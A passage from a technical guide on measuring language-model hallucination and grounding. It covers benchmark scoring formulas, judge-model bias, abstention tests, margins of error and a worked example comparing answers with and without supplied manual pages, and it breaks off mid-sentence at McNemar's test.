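Anyone who uses a model as the grader should therefore check its grades against those of people who know the field. For example, two experts can grade about 100 randomly chosen replies without seeing the model's grades. If the experts disagree with each other, the question or the grading rule probably needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model's instructions need work. It also helps to have them grade an extra sample of replies that the model marked incorrect, since Roberts and colleagues found that many of the answers their automatic marking rejected were not clearly wrong.

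Changing the model that grades answers usually has a modest effect on scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model for its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. A small difference between scores from different graders is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

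### Three scores from four counts

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the number partially correct, $i$ the number incorrect and $a$ the number of questions the model did not attempt. AA-Omniscience reports three scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

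The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either got wrong or declined. It leaves out correct answers, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong, though people often read it that way. It can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If it improves and correctly answers 25 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 30 wrong, but its hallucination rate becomes 30 out of 35, or 86%.

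One weakness of the net score is that a model can score zero by declining every question, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models when the test launched. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, while one that declined everything would still score zero. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the field, so a report should give the four counts and let readers apply their own penalty.

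### From the 2025 launch to the 2026 standings

The best accuracy at launch in November 2025 was 39%, shared by xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 didn't get the other 61% of the questions right, and its hallucination rate of 81% means it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, for a net score of about −10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% right and so about 31% wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got only 16% right, but it declined to answer so often that its net score was about −6, higher than GPT-5's.

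Scores then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis reported that by March 2026 the best net score on the original test was 33, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, then corrected some of the rest and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with the latest ones.

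Even on this harder set, the top models now do far better than any model available at launch. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%.

The published figures are enough to work out the rest. Fable 5.1's net score is its percentage right minus its percentage wrong, so it got 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, write $A$ for accuracy in percent, $N$ for the net score and $H$ for the hallucination rate as a fraction. The percentage wrong is $H(100-A)$, so

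$$N = A - H(100 - A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \frac{N + 100H}{1+H} = \frac{54 + 11}{1.11} \approx 58.6$$

That makes about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table compares the two models, with rounded figures:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partially right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
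| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gets more answers right, but about a quarter of its definite answers are wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Gemini 4 Carbon scores eight points higher. If it cancels out only half of one, as Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 scores about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, which is too close to rank them given the rounding. A mechanic who might overtighten a bolt because of a wrong answer should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, but someone collecting ideas to check later could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

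A model can also make very few errors because it answers very few questions. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, and by the same equation the model must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Why knowing more does not mean erring less

The most knowledgeable model has often guessed when it should have abstained. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but trailed other leading models at avoiding hallucination. Two months later, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. It still had the best net score at the time because its correct answers made up for its wrong guesses.

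Accuracy depends mainly on how many facts a model can recall, while the number of wrong answers also depends on what it does when recall fails. Different parts of a model's development seem to affect accuracy and wrong answers. Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Some small models had better net scores than much larger ones, so training a model to decline may matter as much as giving it more facts.

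Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on closed-book questions and reported the results in the model's system card, a September 2026 report on its abilities and safety. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers, so it would look better to a user who checked only accuracy, but it also gave more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the two models know roughly the same facts, only about half of the extra answers can have been right.

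This fits Fable 5.1's position in the standings, since Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The 1 November figures do not include version 5.2 of either, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A model's wording is also a poor guide to whether it is guessing. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A tester should therefore grade the answer's content and ignore how certain it sounds.

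### Differences between fields

A model's overall score can hide large differences between fields. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net scores in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. A law firm or an engineering company therefore has good reason to run its own test.

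Language also matters, and AA-Omniscience is entirely in English. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reports that the model answered 70.8% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Another test used questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of those questions and got 12.1% wrong, so it answered at most about a third correctly. The two sets of questions differ in more than language, but a company that works in Polish or Thai should not rely on English scores.

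Low scores in one field can also come from bad questions. In Know2Guess, medicine was the weakest of five fields for all nine models. Qwen3.5-9B, the best model overall, had a reliability of 25.0% in medicine, compared with 68.0% in science and 72.4% on commonsense questions. These results don't necessarily mean that the models know very little medicine.

Qwen3-8B's 24.1% reliability in medicine looks suspicious, though. About a fifth of the medical questions were unanswerable, and the model declined all of those, which accounts for about 20 points of its score. It can therefore have answered only about one in twenty of the remaining questions correctly. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, so random guessing would have gotten about 25% of them right.

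A sample question printed by Meng and colleagues suggests an explanation for the low scores on medical questions. It asks which of several findings would not occur in the liver of a long-term heavy drinker, but the list of options is missing, so even a liver specialist could not answer it. If many of the medical questions lost their options in this way, the low scores reflect faults in the test more than gaps in the models' knowledge. Asking a specialist to answer a few dozen questions, without the source but with unlimited time, would catch this kind of fault before anyone ran a model.

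### How many questions are enough

A test uses a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its result needs a margin of error. If a model gets a fraction $x$ of $n$ questions right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

$$x \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions, 7 with 200, 4 with 500 and 3 with 1,000. Meng and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test questions and recalculates the score. Their 10,000 samples gave an interval of 54.1% to 60.0% for Qwen3.5-9B's overall reliability of 57.0%. The formula gives the same interval.

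The net score needs a slightly different formula, because each question can add a point, subtract one or do neither. If $r$ is the fraction right and $w$ the fraction wrong, the margin in points is

$$196\sqrt{\frac{(r+w)-(r-w)^2}{n}}$$

With 3,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The eight-point gap between them is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be. On a company's own test of 200 questions, the margins would grow to about 11 and 8 points, and an eight-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

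A general test also gives a less precise measure of accuracy on a narrow topic, because fewer of its questions cover that topic. Version 1.1 has about 71 questions per topic on average, so a model with 60% accuracy on a typical topic has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 600 public questions in the original version included only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using them to judge individual fields or topics.

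Jackson and colleagues ran some models on the same questions ten times and found that the net score hardly changed. The models therefore behaved consistently on those questions, but repeating them cannot show how the models would do on different ones.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions from one pump manual are not, because a model may get most of them right if it was trained on the manual and most of them wrong if it wasn't. Taking a few questions from each of many manuals is better. If that is impossible, a tester can bootstrap whole manuals instead of single questions, which will usually give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

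The formulas also fail when a model makes no mistakes. If it answers 100 questions correctly, the first formula gives an error rate of zero with no margin of error. A model with a true error rate of 3% would still give no wrong answers about one time in twenty. Showing that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong would require about 300 questions without a wrong answer.

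## Testing answers drawn from supplied documents

A short answer from memory needs only one grade: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When a model answers from documents, a tester has to check whether the documents support each claim, whether the answer is complete, whether each citation leads to the passage that supports the claim, and whether the model declines to answer when the passages are missing or defective.

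### One answer, graded claim by claim

Suppose the mechanic describes the pump and asks for the maximum casing-bolt torque with dry threads and with lubricated threads. The software supplies two passages. Passage 1 is the casing-bolt table from the current manual, which gives lower limits for lubricated threads but no reason for them. Passage 2 is a page from an older edition that uses the frame's former name, MTX, and does not mention bolts. The model's answer makes four claims and cites a passage for each:

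| Claim | Passage cited | True? | Supported? | Right citation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit with dry threads is 59 pound-feet | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bolts are 5/8 inch in diameter | 2 | Yes | Yes, by passage 1 | No |
| Lubricant reduces friction in the threads | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Goulds calls this frame the MTX | 2 | No, it is now the MTi | Yes | Yes |

Three claims are true and three have support, but the two sets differ. The claim about friction is true but unsupported. It is harmless, and a grader might be tempted to pass it as common knowledge. A grader who does that will also be tempted to pass a torque value that the model remembered, which the mechanic could not check against the page. The claim about the MTX is false but would pass any test of support, so the tester also needs to check which edition each passage comes from.

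The answer also leaves out the limit for lubricated threads, which passage 1 gives as 53 newton-metres. A tester who grades only the claims in the answer will miss this omission. To catch it, the tester needs a list of the points a good answer must contain, written before the model sees the question.

Some claims have only partial support. For example, "The limit is 59 pound-feet for any casing" overstates a row that covers only ductile iron. *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on generating scientific surveys, has a useful rubric for judging support. A claim is fully supported if the source backs every material part of it, partially supported if the source backs only some of it or the claim overstates the source, and unsupported otherwise. The judge is instructed not to use outside knowledge and to identify the strongest passage and its page. The paper's headline figure combines full and partial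 support, which is too lenient for a torque limit, so an engineering team should report the two separately.

### How FACTS Grounding grades an answer

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark for long answers based on a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its second version, which works like this:

1. People write a request about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from a field such as finance, medicine or law. They add an instruction to use only that document.
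2. The model being tested writes its answer.
3. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the answer is grounded. It passes only if every claim either has support in the prompt or needs none. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
4. The judges also decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if everything in it has support.
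5. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the two.

The fourth step stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but it doesn't help the user. The check is still lenient, and an answer that covers most of a request might pass it. Cheng and colleagues use a stricter method for questions about images, in which people list the essential facts for each question and a judge checks the answer against the list. This method would also work for technical documents.

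The all-or-nothing rule in the third step makes long answers more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has only a 67% chance of passing. A tester comparing systems whose answers differ in length should therefore also report the share of supported claims.

Using two judges reduces the effect of one model favouring its own answers, but it doesn't make the judges accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct the counts:

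| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Grounded answers wrongly failed, out of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Agreement with the human ratings | 76% | 72% |

The humans passed 79% of the answers, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with them 79% of the time without finding any errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges with a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. The judges' errors partly cancel out in the final score, and they passed 70% of the answers on average. This makes the benchmark reasonable for comparing models if the judges make similar errors on each one, but a single verdict from either judge is weak evidence about a single answer.

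### Citations that agree with a claim but did not produce it

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) separately scores whether a model cites the right document, whether it picks the right snippet, and whether the citation supports the claim. These distinctions matter with a long manual, because a mechanic who gets the right manual but the wrong page still has to search for the answer.

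Companies often automate the last of these checks with a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, a task called natural language inference. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic checkers against human judgments. They measured the chance that a checker gives a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One inference model scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. MiniCheck, a purpose-built checker, was steadier, at 0.88 and 0.85, but was not the best on either set. A good published score is therefore not enough reason to choose a checker without trying it on one's own documents.

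A model that remembers 59 pound-feet can cite the table simply because the table agrees with its memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by taking a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replacing it throughout the passages with a false one, and asking the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

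Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be tested this way came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims drawn from the documents. The share from memory also depended on how far the replacement was from the truth. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Small changes make a fairer test, because a model may be right to reject a date that is off by a century.

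An inference model could not distinguish remembered claims from claims read in the supplied passages, even though the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. On average, it gave higher support scores to the claims Qwen2.5-7B had remembered than to those it had read. This is worrying for technical work, where a wrong number can appear in a sentence that otherwise matches the source. A simple program could also check whether the cited passage contains the exact number and unit.

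A maintenance team can run the same experiment by changing 59 to 62 in a test copy of the manual. The replies may not all fit into two groups. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the edited value and the value from memory, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Many engineers would consider this the best possible reply, so it needs its own grade.

### Passages that should make a model decline

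A missing passage is only one reason for a model to decline to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of defect in the question or passages. It began with 200 questions that strong models had answered correctly, half with a single passage each and half with several. Language models then rewrote the questions or passages, using a catalogue of 176 instructions, to introduce a defect at one of three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest strength, but should decline and name the kind of defect at the other two.

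Muhamed and colleagues had four models check every rewritten item and kept only those that all four approved. This was sensible because, on the single-passage test, the models approved 91% of their own items on average but only 82% of one another's. The final tests had 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 with several passages. A human expert checked 180 from each and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of those with several passages.

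Here are the six kinds of defect, with pump examples. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which models answered when they should have declined, averaged across models:

| Defect | Pump example | One passage | Several passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question says "the pump", and the text covers two | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | Two pages give different limits for the same bolts | 12% | 44% |
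| Missing information | The row for this frame is absent | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | The question asks about a part that this pump does not have | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about one bolt size, but the text gives only a range for all sizes | 6% | 53% |
| Request for opinion | The question asks which pump looks better, and the text gives only dimensions | 10% | 33% |

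The headline results look worse than those in this table because a refusal counted as correct only if the model named the right defect. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one passage (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, models usually declined but said that information was missing, which is a small mistake for most users. It is unsafe when models answer anyway, which they did for half of the ambiguous questions with one passage and more than half of the missing-information questions with several passages.

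A model can also refuse too often. Given one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Testers should count these needless refusals, as in a closed-book test. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls their share the over-abstention rate.

The models tested in RefusalBench date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The defects are also artificial, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that real documents can be unreliable in messier ways. The list of six defects will probably stay useful longer than the scores, because a tester can make a few examples of each from any manual.

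A passage can also be clear, relevant and wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support a wrong answer and placed them among other retrieved text. Three small models usually declined to answer when the evidence was missing. But when the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions even when explicitly told to abstain if necessary, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

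Setiawan counts repeating a planted error as a failure, whereas Abbas and colleagues treat it as proof that the model used the supplied documents. Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, but a company has to choose one before it starts grading. If the manual is the final authority, an answer that repeats its figure should be marked correct even if the figure is wrong. If the collection includes forum posts or old editions, the model should report the disagreement.

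### Making a test from an organisation's own documents

Public benchmarks cannot show how a system will behave with a particular company's archive. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe a free software tool that builds a test of abstention from any collection of text:

1. A program splits the text into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into one or more separate facts.
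2. The model writes a question and answer for each fact.
3. Filters remove questions that are too similar to others, in wording or meaning.
4. The software takes one question and removes its question-and-answer pair from the collection.
5. The model being tested gets the question with some or all of the remaining pairs, and it should decline to answer. The software then restores the pair and moves on to the next question.

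Because the software removed the answer, nobody has to decide case by case whether the model should have declined. A judge model only has to recognise a refusal, which is much easier than checking facts.

Foo and colleagues used the method to write 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules, and tested GPT-4o on them. With a basic prompt and no documents, it declined only 1.8% of the questions. When a retriever supplied the five most similar remaining pairs, it declined 40.2%, and a stricter prompt to use only the supplied documents raised this to 60.7%. It still answered the other 130 questions without the information it needed, and 87 of those answers, covering about a quarter of all the questions, were mostly incorrect.

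*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar effect of retrieval. Across 40 configurations, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with a single search. The rate fell when models could request more searches, so testers should use the same retrieval settings as the finished product.

An engineering company would have to adapt the tool, because its instructions for extracting facts tell the model to skip anything that depends on a table or picture. That would probably exclude the pump's torque limits. People who know the equipment should write the questions about such material themselves, or at least check the ones a model writes.

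Real archives also often give the same information in more than one place. A tester might remove the casing-bolt table and forget that a service bulletin gives the same limit. The model would then find the right answer and lose a point for not declining. Such overlooked answers can be common. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, looked at searches that had missed every document marked as relevant, and had a language model judge whether the retrieved text contained the answer anyway. The model judged that it did in 28% of cases with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. A better retriever can therefore score worse on a test that overlooks these answers, because it finds more of them.

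To check that these answers came from the documents, Kochergin and Konovalov gave the text to a small model, Qwen3-4B. With three of the four retrievers, the model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% without documents. After removing the answer passage, a test builder should therefore read what the retriever returns and grade refusals by whether that text contains the answer.

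### When the judge's own knowledge gets in the way

A model used as a judge can also grade from its own knowledge instead of the supplied document. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which a passage says that people can treat most toothaches at home, then recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether a person could treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer, based on the passage, was yes. The tested model agreed and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. It was right about the danger, but the grade was wrong because its task was to compare the answer with the reference.

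Sun and colleagues had people grade 50 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between them and GPT-4o. The FACTS judges scored much lower, about 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5 when calculated from the counts above, but they had the harder task of checking every claim in a long answer.

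In a larger experiment, *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to judge only whether other answers matched the reference. When the replacements were random, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The models often rejected answers that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the model's own answer, which suggests that memory caused it.

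Changing the instructions helped only a little. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Using GPT-5 as the judge helped far more. It lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Sun and colleagues suspect that newer models may be more biased as judges, partly because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy when it had to answer from memory and ignore a passage that contradicted it. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, so the direct evidence from Lee and colleagues deserves more weight.

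This bias matters most when a document is unusual but correct. If a manufacturer sets a torque limit well below the usual value for that bolt, a judge may reject an answer that correctly gives that limit. It may also accept a claim that the document doesn't support, like the one about friction, because the claim is true. Letting the judge search the web does not reliably fix this. When Foo and colleagues tested a version of Gemini with search, it accepted 59% of the answers they had graded as mostly incorrect.

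As with closed-book tests, the best remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Foo and colleagues drew their sample from every combination of prompt and retrieval method. The sample should also include some cases where the documents contradict common knowledge. If the tester then revises the judge's instructions, a final check should use new answers, since the revised instructions may fit the first sample too closely.

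Human graders need clear instructions too. Abbas and colleagues asked three people to judge whether answers came from the edited passages or from memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic label in 20 cases, and in 18 of them it attributed to memory an answer that had been labeled as coming from the passages. Most of those 18 answers followed the passage but included an objection to it. People seem to read a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake, so graders should judge whether the passage supports an answer separately from whether the answer is true.

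A checked sample can also correct the judge's overall score. If the judge passes a fraction $a$ of the answers that people consider supported and a fraction $b$ of those they do not, and it passes a fraction $q$ of all answers in the full test, the estimated share that is really supported is

$$t = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

In the FACTS sample, GPT-5 passed 73% of the grounded answers and 32% of the ungrounded ones. If it passed 70% of another system's answers and made errors at the same rates, about 93% of those answers would be grounded. This correction is large and imprecise, because the sample had only 68 ungrounded answers, which gives the 32% a margin of error of about 11 points. A company relying on such a correction should include plenty of ungrounded answers in its checked sample.

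## Comparing the two on the same questions

To measure how much supplied documents help, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions with and without them. If the questions differ, a gap between the two scores could come from the questions rather than the documents, even if both scores are accurate.

### Scores that cannot be subtracted

The FACTS results look like a ready-made comparison, because they list closed-book and document scores for the same models side by side. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), an announcement from December 2025, ranks 15 models on four tests. These are the scores of five of them on two of the tests, with the 95% margins that Cheng and colleagues give:

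| Model | Closed-book questions | Grounding in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% ± 1.8 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1% ± 2.1 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% ± 2.0 | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% ± 2.0 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the effect of supplying documents, because the columns come from different tasks. This applies both to Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 7 points lower with documents, and to Claude 4.5 Opus, which scores 32 points higher. The closed-book questions ask for one short fact, such as who played harmonica on the theme of the American television series *The Rockford Files*. The grounding requests call for long answers, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

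Cheng and colleagues also made the closed-book questions hard on purpose, keeping only those that five models with published weights had all answered wrongly from memory. A less strict filter would have raised the closed-book scores for the same models, and so changed the difference between the columns. The suite's web search test has a similar problem, because the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

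The grading differs too. For the closed-book questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with a reference answer, while the grounding judges checked long answers against a document. Abstentions also lower closed-book accuracy, by different amounts for each model. Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% of the closed-book questions and Claude 4.5 Opus declined 14.0%. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6%, so its accuracy was only 16.0%, although it correctly answered about half of the questions it attempted.

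Comparisons within a column are more reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 points below o3 on the closed-book questions but 34 points above it on grounding, so a model that recalls more facts is not necessarily better at keeping to a document. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two grounding judges and may have favoured its own answers.

Splitting one benchmark into two sets of questions can mislead in the same way. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) divides 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine into 1,601 "closed-book solvable" and 1,665 "source-grounded" ones. Sixteen model configurations scored an average of 32.6 points higher on the closed-book set. This gap does not by itself show that models do better from memory than from sources, because the two sets contain different questions.

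The tested models answered both sets of questions without seeing any source. The labels come from an earlier check, when a panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models tried each question without its source fact. Questions the panel could answer became the closed-book set. The gap therefore mostly shows that questions some leading models can answer from memory are also easier for other models.

The two sets also differ in rated difficulty. The closed-book set has 98% of the questions rated easiest, and the other set has 88% of those rated hardest. Khudov compared questions with the same rating, still found gaps of 25 to 32 points at the three harder levels, and concluded that the mix of difficulty levels does not explain the result. But a language model helped set those ratings, and they may not reflect how often a fact appears in training text, which strongly affects recall. A second run with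 the source facts in the prompt would have measured the effect of documents directly. It would have been cheap, since the original run cost about $98 for all 16 configurations.

Matching two sets of questions properly is hard. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *KLEAR*, a study of Korean exam questions, that accuracy fell from 88.5% when a question spelled out how a rule applied to 60.0% when several rules competed. But the share of questions needing specialist knowledge also rose, from 40.3% to 77.3%, so either difference could explain the fall. They then wrote harder questions that needed the same knowledge as the originals, and 287 of the 1,964 drafts were usable. Researchers comparing memory with documents can avoid the need for matching by asking each question twice, once from memory and once with the document supplied.

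### One set of questions, four conditions

Two conditions are enough to show whether documents help. Adding two more shows how much of the benefit survives an imperfect search, and what an unhelpful page does to the answers:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No document | The question alone | What the model can recall |
| Right page | The question and a sufficient passage | How well the model reads when the search is perfect |
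| Own retrieval | The question and whatever the retriever finds | What users will get |
| Irrelevant page | The question and a page that does not help | How an unhelpful page changes the answers |

Everything else should stay the same, including the model, its settings, the permission to abstain and the grader. The grader should mark whether each answer is true, rather than whether a document supports it, because answers from memory have no supplied document to check against. The grader should not be told which condition an answer came from.

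The first three conditions give three differences in accuracy. The gap with perfect documents is accuracy with the right page minus accuracy without a document. The gap in practice is accuracy with the documents the system retrieves itself minus accuracy without a document. The first gap minus the second is the accuracy lost to retrieval. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well agents remember their past work with a user, reports a similar loss under the name "Gold-to-Pipeline gap".

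People also lose accuracy when they have to search. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test on 800 PDF files. People answered 99.4% of the questions correctly when they had the right pages and 82.2% when they had to use a keyword search engine, a loss of 17.2 points. The best model, which used the same kind of search, also scored 82.2%. Measuring how much accuracy the model lost to searching requires testing it with the right pages, because it might not have scored 99.4% with them.

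The irrelevant page shows whether adding unhelpful text changes the answers. If the model makes more mistakes with an irrelevant page than with no page, the text is misleading it. If it declines more questions, the page may be stopping it from answering from memory. The irrelevant page should be about as long as the right one, so that length doesn't affect the comparison.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of page matters. The researchers gave two small models the right passage among several others, then replaced the most confusing of the other passages with less confusing ones, keeping the number and length of passages fixed. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 6.0 points for one model and 4.5 for the other. A page about the neighbouring 3198 pump is therefore likely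 to be a harder test than a page about holiday pay. A team that has the resources should try both.

### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a maintenance team writes 200 questions from its manuals and gets these results. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows divide the own-retrieval results by whether the retriever found the right page:

| Condition | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
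|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 200 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Right page | 200 | 184 | 10 | 6 |
| Own retrieval | 200 | 155 | 28 | 17 |
| Own retrieval, page found | 160 | 147 | 8 | 5 |
| Own retrieval, page missed | 40 | 8 | 20 | 12 |

Accuracy is 35% from memory, 92% with the right page and 77.5% with the system's own retrieval. The three differences, in percentage points, are:

$$\text{gap with perfect documents} = 92 - 35 = 57$$

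$$\text{gap in practice} = 77.5 - 35 = 42.5$$

$$\text{loss to retrieval} = 92 - 77.5 = 14.5$$

The last two rows of the table suggest that better search would probably help this team more than a better generator. When the retriever found the right page, the system got 147 of 160 questions right, or 92%, the same accuracy as with the right page supplied. When the retriever missed the page, the system got only 8 of 40 right, and those 40 questions accounted for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. Before spending money on search, the team should check how the model did on the same 40 questions when it had the right page, in case they are harder.

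A team that looked only at the hallucination rate used by AA-Omniscience would miss most of the improvement:

$$\text{from memory: } \frac{90}{90+40} \approx 69\% \qquad \text{with retrieval: } \frac{28}{28+17} \approx 62\%$$

The number of wrong answers fell from 90 to 28, but the rate changed little because abstentions also fell, from 40 to 17. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 45% to 14%, which shows the change much better. The net score rose from −10 to 63.5.

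To check that the gain in accuracy isn't due to chance, the team can sort the questions by whether the model got them right in each condition:

| | Right with retrieval | Not right with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Not right from memory | 93 | 37 | 130 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. Retrieval gained 93 right answers and lost 8. If it made no difference overall, each of these 101 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

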